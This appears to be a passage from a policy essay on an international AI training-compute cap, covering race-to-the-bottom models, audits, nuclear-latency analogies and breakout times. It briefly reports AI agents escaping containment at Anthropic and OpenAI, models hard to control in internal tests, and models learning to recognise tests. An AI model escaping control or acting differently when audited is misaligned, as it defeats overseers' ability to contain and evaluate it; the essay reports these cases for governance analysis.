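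Staff at the leading companies are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke to Axios. They said unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, but the pauses make their account easier to believe.

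The leaders also lack the security that the risk calls for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relays a finding that Anthropic and OpenAI rate at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

These incidents do not prove that incumbents are more dangerous than late entrants, because incumbents have the strongest models, run the most agents and disclose more of what goes wrong. Anthropic found its three escapes because it searched 141,000 records, and a newcomer that kept no records would have reported none. But the incidents do weaken the claim that experience makes a developer safe. OpenAI had been training frontier models for years before July, and its first round of repairs lasted about a month.

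A developer can start late and still work carefully. Anthropic was founded in 2021, six years after OpenAI, and now has the best score in the index. Meta has had an AI laboratory since 2013 and scores half as much. Under a cap, a late entrant has one advantage, which is that others have already tested similar models until they failed. It can learn from the leaders' accidents before it repeats their experiments, provided that the leaders publish enough detail and the newcomer uses it.

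### Making entry conditional on safety

A treaty could let any developer train up to the ceiling once independent auditors had confirmed that it met a common standard. If the standard were a score of 2.0 on the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass and everyone else would fail, so the rule would work much like a fixed limit on licences. If it were 2.7, nobody could train. Google DeepMind would pass the 2.0 mark by only 0.01, and the scores are averaged opinions, which are too rough to decide such a close case. Auditors should instead check specific practices, such as whether a named official can stop a run, whether an outside team has tried to steal the weights, and whether the developer can detect an escape within minutes.

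The standard would have to apply to incumbents as well as newcomers. Otherwise, excluded states would see it as protection for the incumbents, and this year's accidents would be evidence for that view.

Auditors would also need more access than companies now grant voluntarily. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should have access to the models and complete transcripts, and be able to interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Access to training data matters more as models learn to recognise tests, because good behaviour during an audit then proves less. A treaty could require companies to grant this access, so that investigators would not have to stay on good terms with them.

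Because admission is hard to reverse, a developer could enter in stages, first training at a hundredth of the cap, then at a tenth, with an audit before each increase. The audits would expose poor practice while the models were still fairly weak. But the delay could look like exclusion to a state that had waited years for its turn.

Many governments would need help to enforce such a standard. State-backed AI safety institutes have spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though progress on responsible AI has been uneven and slower than deployment. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that agencies can pool their testers, and a small state could send staff to take part. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent for international inspection where the regulator lacks independence. Inspectors visit Chinese reactors and work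 with agencies inside the Party-led government. This gives other countries some evidence of what is happening, though it does not make the agencies independent.

The leaders could also share their safety methods. A design for monitoring agents or isolating a test network takes far less work to copy than to invent, and it would do little to help a rival build a stronger model. Some safety research is harder to share because it would help rivals more. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make models follow instructions safely, but it also made them much more useful. Sharing has other limits too. If thirty developers adopted the same monitor, they would all have its flaws, and other developers could still decline to use it.

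The quickest remedy for a state with no capable regulator may be to have its developers train in a foreign data centre that treaty inspectors already supervise. The operator could keep the weights on site, record every large run and enforce the security standard, while the developers decided what their models were for and served their customers remotely. The home government would still need some expertise, but it would not have to build a full inspectorate first.

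One objection is that the newcomer would depend on the host, which could cut it off in a dispute or copy its work. A site run jointly by several states would reduce this danger, especially if no single government could order a shutdown. But it would also hold many developers' weights in one place, making it an exceptional target for spies. It would therefore need much better security than even the leading companies have today.

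## How near-parity changes the pressure to cut corners

Audits can show how carefully a developer works, but that care depends partly on how close its rivals are. A developer with a two-year lead can spend a month repeating a test that gave a worrying result and still be ahead, while one with a three-week lead would lose it. Catch-up shortens leads, so it could make every developer more reckless, including those that were careful when they were far ahead. But a cap also reduces what a developer gains by moving fast.

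### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

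A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e, for enmity, measures how bad it is to lose. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal, and a weak one can overtake a strong one by dropping a few precautions.

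Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know. In the table, Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | s = μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
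| Only its own capability | s = c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | s = Δ/e for the best team | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

When teams have no information, they all pick the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to a rival. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

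When everyone's capability is public, the second-best team can overtake a leader with safety level s only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving it a reason to overtake.

Suppose e is 1 and the best two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the follower improves to 1.4, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. At exact parity, the leader takes no precautions.

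### Two teams and five teams

The next table applies the formulas with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. With public information, the risk rises because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks. That gap is μ/(n + 1), or 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

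An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model where the main danger is speed. Each company decides how much of its computing to devote to capability research, and a catastrophe at one company ruins them all. With two companies, each devotes 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each devotes 50% and the chance is 75%. With either four or five, each devotes 95% and the chance is 81%. Gan chose the inputs to fit a scenario in which three racing companies run a 75% risk, so these numbers illustrate how the risk changes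 and are not forecasts.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

In both models, more rivals usually mean more danger. Surprisingly, the risk in the 2013 model is lowest when teams know nothing about one another. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that taking a few precautions could make it lose the race. This result would be awkward for a treaty, because verification gives the parties more information about each other.

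Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, object that the result depends on two unrealistic assumptions. The first is that the teams know exactly what they must do to beat one another, and that doing slightly more wins everything. The second is that the teams choose only once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise. In a race that goes on for years, information lets teams punish broken promises, which can support restraint.

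*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper that models races for military technology, finds that states may compete less if they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Overall, it finds that public information is safer than private information unless a small lead nearly decides the race. Catch-up makes states more likely to discover they are close, so openness still carries some risk.

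*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how secrecy can undermine restraint. In its model, two firms can agree to advance no faster than safety knowledge does, and each will race if the other breaks the agreement. If new models stay internal for some time before rivals can see them, a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before the other responds. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough.

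These results suggest that a treaty should give parties the information they need to tell whether a rival is obeying the cap, but not its latest model's score on every test. Inspectors could report the size of each training run to all parties and keep detailed capability results confidential, at least until a model is released.

### What a working cap removes

In the 2013 model, the first powerful AI decides the outcome, and a team that finishes second gets nothing from its own work. A working cap forbids training an AI that powerful. A developer that reaches the ceiling a month after its rival loses a month of sales but can still have an equally good AI. The harm from losing, e, should therefore fall, and if it fell to zero, no team would have anything to gain from cutting safety.

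Gan's model illustrates how much this could matter. In it, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depends on who arrives first, they take 55 months and the risk falls to 12%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint value, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. Removing the contest to be first therefore achieves over 90% of the risk reduction that the common rule does.

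That share depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Companies also race because each bears only part of the danger its research creates. If Gan removes this cause first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. A cap that ended the contest would still leave each company with too little reason to worry about the harm it could do to others.

A cap also works against safety. When all developers have the same limit on training compute, their capabilities become more alike, so μ falls while n rises. With no information about capabilities, safety is μ/(en). Two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 choose complete safety. If catch-up leads to five teams with μ = 1, they choose complete safety only if e is 0.2 or less. In this example, the cap has to cut the stakes by at least four-fifths to offset the closer and more crowded race.

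Fudenberg and Koh find that parity can also help restraint. In one equilibrium of their model, the leader slows or stops until the follower catches up, and the two then cooperate by advancing together at the same speed as safety knowledge. Whether firms cooperate depends on the risk of disaster and on what they gain by racing. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the effective risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent restraint is impossible. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable. Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

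In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the leader slows down but its rival never does, the leader only gives away its lead. A treaty could help by leading each firm to expect restraint from the other.

### Why a follower may be more reckless before it catches up

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race between two states can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. In their model, each state can use a risky technology at once or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is very weak, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. But a capable and very hostile follower may cut corners while it is behind, because that is its only chance of winning, and the risk then falls when it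 catches up.

An experiment with people offers some support for this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe moves raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players took more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round.

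This evidence is tentative. The study did not support its preregistered hypotheses, and these patterns come from later exploratory analysis. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a reckless AI developer endangers everyone.

In a different laboratory race, Kassab and Xie (2025, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*) found that players put in the most effort when they were tied. Effort isn't the same as recklessness, but the result suggests that a follower that has caught up may still be in a hurry, even if it feels less desperate.

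### Where the pressure survives

A cap stops developers from winning by training a larger model, but they can still gain by reaching the ceiling early. In the first example, Follower A reaches it two years before Follower B and can sell a better model in the meantime. RAND has modelled how a temporary lead could become lasting, as better AI leads to wider use, more hardware and more capital. If these effects are strong, B has a reason to skip tests that would delay its training, even though it could still reach the ceiling later.

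Customers also create pressure to cut corners. When several developers have equally capable models, buyers can easily switch to a developer that releases sooner, charges less or refuses fewer requests. This can lead companies to cut corners even when there is no final prize to win. Stafford and colleagues give the example of Meta, which they say knowingly used Facebook algorithms that promoted anger in order to protect its market share. They rely on a whistleblower's claims, but the incentive is familiar.

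Developers can also compete in research that the cap doesn't limit. Once everyone has the same training budget, better algorithms may be the main way to get ahead, along with reinforcement learning if the cap doesn't cover it. Gan calculates that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding immediately, but secret research would give them a reason to hurry again.

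The cap may also not last, and developers who expect it to collapse want to be in a strong position when it does. In the earlier example with five teams and μ = 1, suppose the harm from losing an uncapped race is e = 1. If developers see a 20% chance of such a race, the expected harm is 0.2 and they still choose complete safety. If they see a 40% chance, the expected harm is 0.4 and their safety level falls to 0.5. This is a rough use of the model, but it shows how doubt about a treaty could weaken safety before anyone breaks it.

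Minimum safety standards help less while companies are still competing. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The improvement would be larger if the companies didn't respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. Stafford and colleagues find a similar response among states, where making a technology safer can encourage them to deploy more dangerous versions of it.

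### A lead as time for safety

One argument against catch-up is that a clear lead gives the leader time to be careful. A developer that is a year ahead can delay a model by six months and still be first. Once followers catch up, it cannot delay without falling behind.

Parrack argues that the United States could use its advantage in compute this way, since he estimates that a leading American company's 3.5-fold edge over its Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. This speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, which is consistent with Gan's assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the rate of progress.

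The American company could therefore match its rival's research speed with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It could also give up a six-month lead to make its models safer, then regain that lead in just under seven months, because at 1.9 times its rival's speed it gains 0.9 months of progress on its rival each month. Parrack adds that going slower may lose little time, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

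The calculation compares two companies, so the advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips in one project and the United States did not. Once followers reached the cap, the leader's lead in training compute would be gone for good, and it could pull ahead again only through better algorithms or other work that the cap allows.

One objection is that leaders have seldom used a lead to improve safety. Stafford and colleagues recall that physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of a German bomb had helped to justify the project, but the United States went ahead with the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Later, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, President Eisenhower allowed commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although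 he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war.

OpenAI's two training pauses this year came after its agents had escaped, and several leading companies have weakened their promises to pause even if others don't. These few cases can't show how leaders usually behave, but they show that a leader can have time to slow down and still lack a reason to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose capability is far ahead of its safety keeps racing because waiting would cost it too much profit and it would still risk disaster during the pause.

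A lead therefore improves safety only if the leader wants to use the extra time for safety work. A cap can give a developer the same time without a lead, because rivals may not train past the ceiling while the developer repeats its tests. But the developer then depends on the treaty for that time. If the treaty fails after followers have caught up, the developer will no longer have a lead to provide that time instead.

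### Trading knowledge for restraint

The leader could also use its lead to bargain for restraint from followers. Stafford and Trager study this bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency), a preliminary working paper released by the Centre for the Governance of AI. They compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up the bomb could get help with civilian nuclear technology.

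In the model, two states begin with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and has a small chance of being transformative AI, which wins the race for the discoverer. Under the bargain, the follower stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

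The leader is certain to win, and the follower gets new technology for free. Both also have fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the follower receives only technology the leader has already tested.

The bargain often works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one numerical example, both sides cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the follower prefers to try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more, the leader prefers to keep its knowledge to itself, because the follower is no longer much of a threat.

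High stakes can help the two sides cooperate. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in this example from 4 to 1, there is no gap at which both sides cooperate. The follower would accept a deal whatever the gap, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to offer one.

The bargain fails altogether if ordinary AI discoveries are too valuable, because the follower then wants to do its own research and the leader doesn't want to share. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) uses a different economic model and reaches a related conclusion, that a leader may refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. AI is such a technology, and its ordinary uses are already worth a great deal, so this is a serious obstacle to the bargain. But if ordinary discoveries are worth very little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up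 without a deal.

Paying the follower not to race can fail where sharing knowledge works. A follower that takes money and does no research falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The follower can foresee this and will start racing before its threat to race becomes worthless. The leader can foresee that too, so the two may never make a deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Money still works in some cases, especially when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly.

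The parties don't always need perfect verification. Stafford and Trager find cases in which both keep to the bargain even though the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research. This is more likely when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious harm, since cheating then brings little benefit. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can agree to share some of them on a fixed schedule. But a leader that has had bad luck in its research may have nothing to share when the date comes, and the follower can't tell this from cheating.

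This bargain would suit a treaty that keeps followers below the ceiling better than one that lets them reach it. Under the bargain, the follower agrees to stay behind and the leader is free to go on to the breakthrough, which a cap would forbid. A leader that cannot pursue the breakthrough has less reason to share knowledge in return for restraint, though it may still want to prevent accidents and misuse elsewhere. It also has less to offer as followers catch up, so a government that wanted to make this trade would have to offer it early, while its developers still knew something the followers did not.

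## Ceiling-level capability as a head start on breaking the cap

A developer that can train a model at the ceiling can probably train one above it. It already has the staff, the data and the code, and mainly needs to run more chips for longer. Each state that catches up therefore gains latent capacity, meaning it lawfully holds what it would need to break the cap quickly. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear technology since the 1940s, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. More than thirty countries have had such technology, and their history is the best evidence of what happens when many states could break a rule quickly.

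### Nuclear latency

A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but hasn't built any. The hardest step is making the fissile material, which is either plutonium or uranium with a high share of uranium-235. Nuclear breakout time usually means the time a state would need to make enough of this material for one bomb. Turning the material into a working weapon takes more time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, lists the main values: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert this much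 between visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, Moore says, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford.

The IAEA also sets a detection time, the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. Other states then have only the rest of the breakout time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year, up from two or three months, by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium.

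Japan and Iran show how differently the world can treat latent nuclear states. Japan can produce fissile material on a large scale, and in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it could build a crude bomb within a year. Other estimates range from under six months to two years, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. Japan accepts IAEA inspections, and hardly anyone thinks it is trying to build a bomb.

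Iran's intentions have been in doubt since 2002, when the world learned of its enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran then enriched more uranium, and by early 2023 an American defence official put its breakout time at about 12 days. In June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month.

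### Whether latency deters, provokes or leads to weapons

Most latent states, meaning those able to build nuclear weapons, have not built them. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset of 31 countries that developed this capacity between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which went on to acquire arsenals. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to target a latent state in a military dispute.

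Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, came to nearly the opposite view. They compared states' enrichment and reprocessing facilities with military and bargaining outcomes, and concluded that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected Iran's latency to do more harm than good to its economy and security. The 2025 bombing fits that prediction, though one case cannot settle the dispute.

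The two results may differ because the effect of latency depends on what a state seems to want. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, tested this with new data on about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them acquired the technology, and compared the change with that in similar pairs where neither had acquired it. The rivals' positions became 8–12% more alike for at least six years if the state with the new technology was not racing to build a bomb, and 10–32% less alike if it was.

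Fuhrmann found the same division elsewhere. Latent states that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Those that raced for a bomb risked preventive attacks and arms races. United Nations votes only loosely measure how threatened a government feels, and researchers usually know how a programme ended when they judge whether it was restrained. Still, the pattern explains why Japan and Iran have fared so differently.

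Latent states have also used their position to bargain. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied how South Korea, Japan and North Korea tried to win concessions from the United States. South Korea sought plutonium technology in the early 1970s to keep American troops from leaving, and North Korea threatened in the early 1990s to produce plutonium for weapons unless it received help with energy. Volpe finds that a state bargains best at about the point where it can make fissile material. Before then, its threat to build a bomb is not credible, and once it is much closer to a bomb, other states doubt its promise to stop.

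Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, disagrees in part. He thinks being closer to a bomb strengthens deterrence, as long as the state can reassure others that it does not intend to build one. A late entrant under a compute cap might bargain the same way, by hinting that it would leave the treaty unless it got more chips or better market access. Both scholars' work suggests that the entrant would also have to convince others that it would stay if they met its demands.

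### Breakout time for a training run

For AI, breakout time is roughly

preparation time + extra FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of their full speed at which the chips run. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a state decides to train a model with 10²⁷. It has 500,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and runs them at 40% of full speed. Together they perform 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second, so the run takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 290 days.

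The table gives training times without preparation for other numbers of chips. The last column assumes that better algorithms get the same result with a third of the computation.

| Chips | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | With algorithms three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 years | 16 months |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 96 days |
| 500,000 | 58 days | 19 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 10 days |
| 5,000,000 | 6 days | 2 days |

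The assumed chip speed is conservative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format. A developer that could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic would need about half the time.

Based on the October 2025 cluster figures given earlier, all the American clusters together could finish the run in about 27 days, and all the Chinese ones in about 125. Neither government could easily use every cluster to train one model, since they belong to rival companies and are in different places. Still, both times are well short of the year's warning that negotiators wanted from Iran.

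Catch-up mainly shortens the preparation for breaking the cap. A state that starts from nothing may need years to buy chips, build a data centre and train staff. A late entrant that has just finished a ceiling-level model has already done all of that, and may only have to move its chips from other work to a training run above the cap.

Even so, a state can reach the ceiling and still be far from a breakout. With 20,000 chips, a developer could train a model up to the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months, but a run ten times as large would take four years. A treaty could therefore allow many states to have ceiling-level models and still leave years of warning before a breakout, provided that few of them had large numbers of chips. But states also want chips for running models, and those chips can usually be switched to training.

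The formula can also be solved for the number of chips, which gives a significant quantity. Suppose inspectors need 30 days to notice a forbidden run and governments want another 180 days to respond. The run must then take at least 210 days, so a state may have no more than about 138,000 chips outside the inspectors' view. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so each state's limit would be about 0.7% of the world's stock.

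### What the formula leaves out

A ceiling-level model can help its owner break the cap. It can write training code, run experiments and look for better algorithms, none of which a compute cap forbids. A state could make its training methods three times as efficient while keeping to the treaty, so other parties would have no violation to detect. Its breakout time on 500,000 chips would then fall from 58 days to 19.

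The state could also continue training the model it already has. This saves little if the new run is much larger than the cap. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a target of 10²⁷, the old model's training supplies at most a tenth of the computation, so 100,000 chips would take about 260 days instead of 290. If the target were only twice the cap, the saving could reach half. The old model's weights may not be a good starting point for a much larger model, but the old model could still produce training data for it.

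A breakout might not need a larger training run at first. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research build better systems, which then do the research faster. A state with enough chips could try to start one by running many copies of its ceiling-level model to do AI research.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines this danger in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Under the proposal, software progress pauses from about 2030 while the number of chips keeps growing, and total compute rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as without the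 build-up, so one that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If the agreement failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and could take less than a day.

A training-compute cap has a similar weakness, because it limits the size of each run but not the number of chips a state can own. If a state's stock grows from 500,000 chips to 5 million, which the cap allows, its breakout time for the same run falls from 58 days to 6. MIRI's draft treaty could slow this growth by limiting how many chips factories make each year.

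Forethought leans towards an agreement that stops the growth in chips and lets software improve slowly. One drawback is that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. But governments could allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips that companies had already bought. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project suggests that someone work out a version of its plan that mainly limits compute.

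The formula also leaves out things that would slow a breakout, such as failed runs and mistakes made in a hurry. Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to build a nuclear device after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq hoped to have a weapon by April 1991, but the programme failed even though the country had spent much of the previous decade building nuclear facilities. The times in the table are best read as the shortest that training could take, though a cautious rival would still plan for them.

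### Hidden chips

Inspectors can estimate how long a breakout would take only for chips they know about. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and investigators could trace many of the others through chip companies' sales records. According to the post, a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to bring about an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

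The delay would be that long because the project would have so little compute. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The hidden project therefore has about 1/200 of the compute used for AI research elsewhere. The AI Futures Project thinks compute drives most progress, so it expects a hidden project to advance very slowly unless it learns of better algorithms from outside.

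The estimate is much less useful for judging how soon a hidden project could break a training cap. By the formula above, 500,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. Even 1.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, about 300,000, could do it in 96 days. If one state owned them all, it would have more than twice the limit of 138,000. A hidden project too small to take over the world may still be large enough to train a model that the treaty forbids. The same percentage also becomes more dangerous as the world's stock of chips grows, so governments would do better to start counting chips early.

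The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has substantial uncertainty. Its fuller analysis, as quoted by a reader, gives an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts a year before the agreement. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. That many chips could finish the run in 19 days.

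In the scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and advancing fast enough to win, and argues that a state would therefore not think it worth trying. One reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow America down even if the hidden project achieved nothing. Others doubted that compute would remain so important. If researchers discovered a far more efficient way to train AI, a few hidden chips might be enough, and *AI 2040* would have companies publish their research. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan also slows progress in algorithms. Nobody can rule out such a discovery, which would make the estimate of a decade badly wrong.

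### Testing the nuclear analogy

The analogy with enriched uranium is weakest on copying. Uranium can't be copied, so a state that wants ten bombs has to make ten times as much as it needs for one. But once a state has trained a forbidden model, that state or a thief can copy it with almost no effort. A breakout by one state could therefore spread the same model to others that had kept to the cap.

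AI and nuclear programs are more alike in their visible signs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that leading AI clusters have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city, so they are hard to miss. But its dataset of more than 500 systems, drawn from public information, covers only an estimated 10–20% of those in existence. Seeing a building also doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here because enrichment leaves a physical product they can weigh and test.

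Civil use makes a state's intentions harder to judge in AI than in nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, and a country can buy the fuel abroad, so a government that enriches to 60% needs to explain why. AI has no similar gap between lawful work and a breakout. Both use the same chips, staff and software. Every large economy wants as many chips as it can get, so a state that builds up latent capacity may only be seeking economic growth.

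This weakens the restraint that made latency tolerable in Fuhrmann's cases. Japan reassures others by opening its plants to inspectors and having no weapons programme. An AI state would have to show that it did not plan to use ordinary commercial equipment in a forbidden way. It could keep its chips where foreign inspectors could monitor them, but it could hardly give up chips to prove its good intentions.

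The speeds also differ. By 2023, Iran could have made enough material for a bomb within days, but it would still have had to build the weapon and a way to deliver it. A model is ready for use soon after training ends, and its owner can immediately use it to help develop the next one. A first bomb can destroy a city, but nobody knows how much power a model somewhat above the ceiling would bring, and it might only be a better programmer.

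### Whether one breakout leads to others

Leaders of latent nuclear states have often said that they would get nuclear weapons if a rival did. President Nasser of Egypt declared in 1961 that his country would get them at any cost if Israel built them, and in 1974 the Shah said that Iran might have to get them if others did. Israel is widely believed to have assembled its first bomb in 1967, yet Egypt never built one, and Iran is not known to have done so. Threats like these can be attempts to restrain a rival, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation.

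Nuclear cascades also developed over years, which gave Egypt time to reconsider and the superpowers time to offer help or apply pressure. If several states could each finish a forbidden training run in two months, a government that suspected a rival might have only days to decide whether to start its own.

The number of latent states can then matter a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that each state thinks every other member has a 2% chance of breaking out this year, and that letting someone else go first would harm it ten times as much as breaking the treaty would. It will break out if it thinks the chance that somebody else will do so is above 10%. That chance is 9.6% with five other members, so the state stays in, but 11.4% with six, so it breaks out. Every other member can make the same calculation, so adding a seventh member could end the treaty. The example assumes that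 going first fully protects a state, which makes the treaty look more fragile than it might be.
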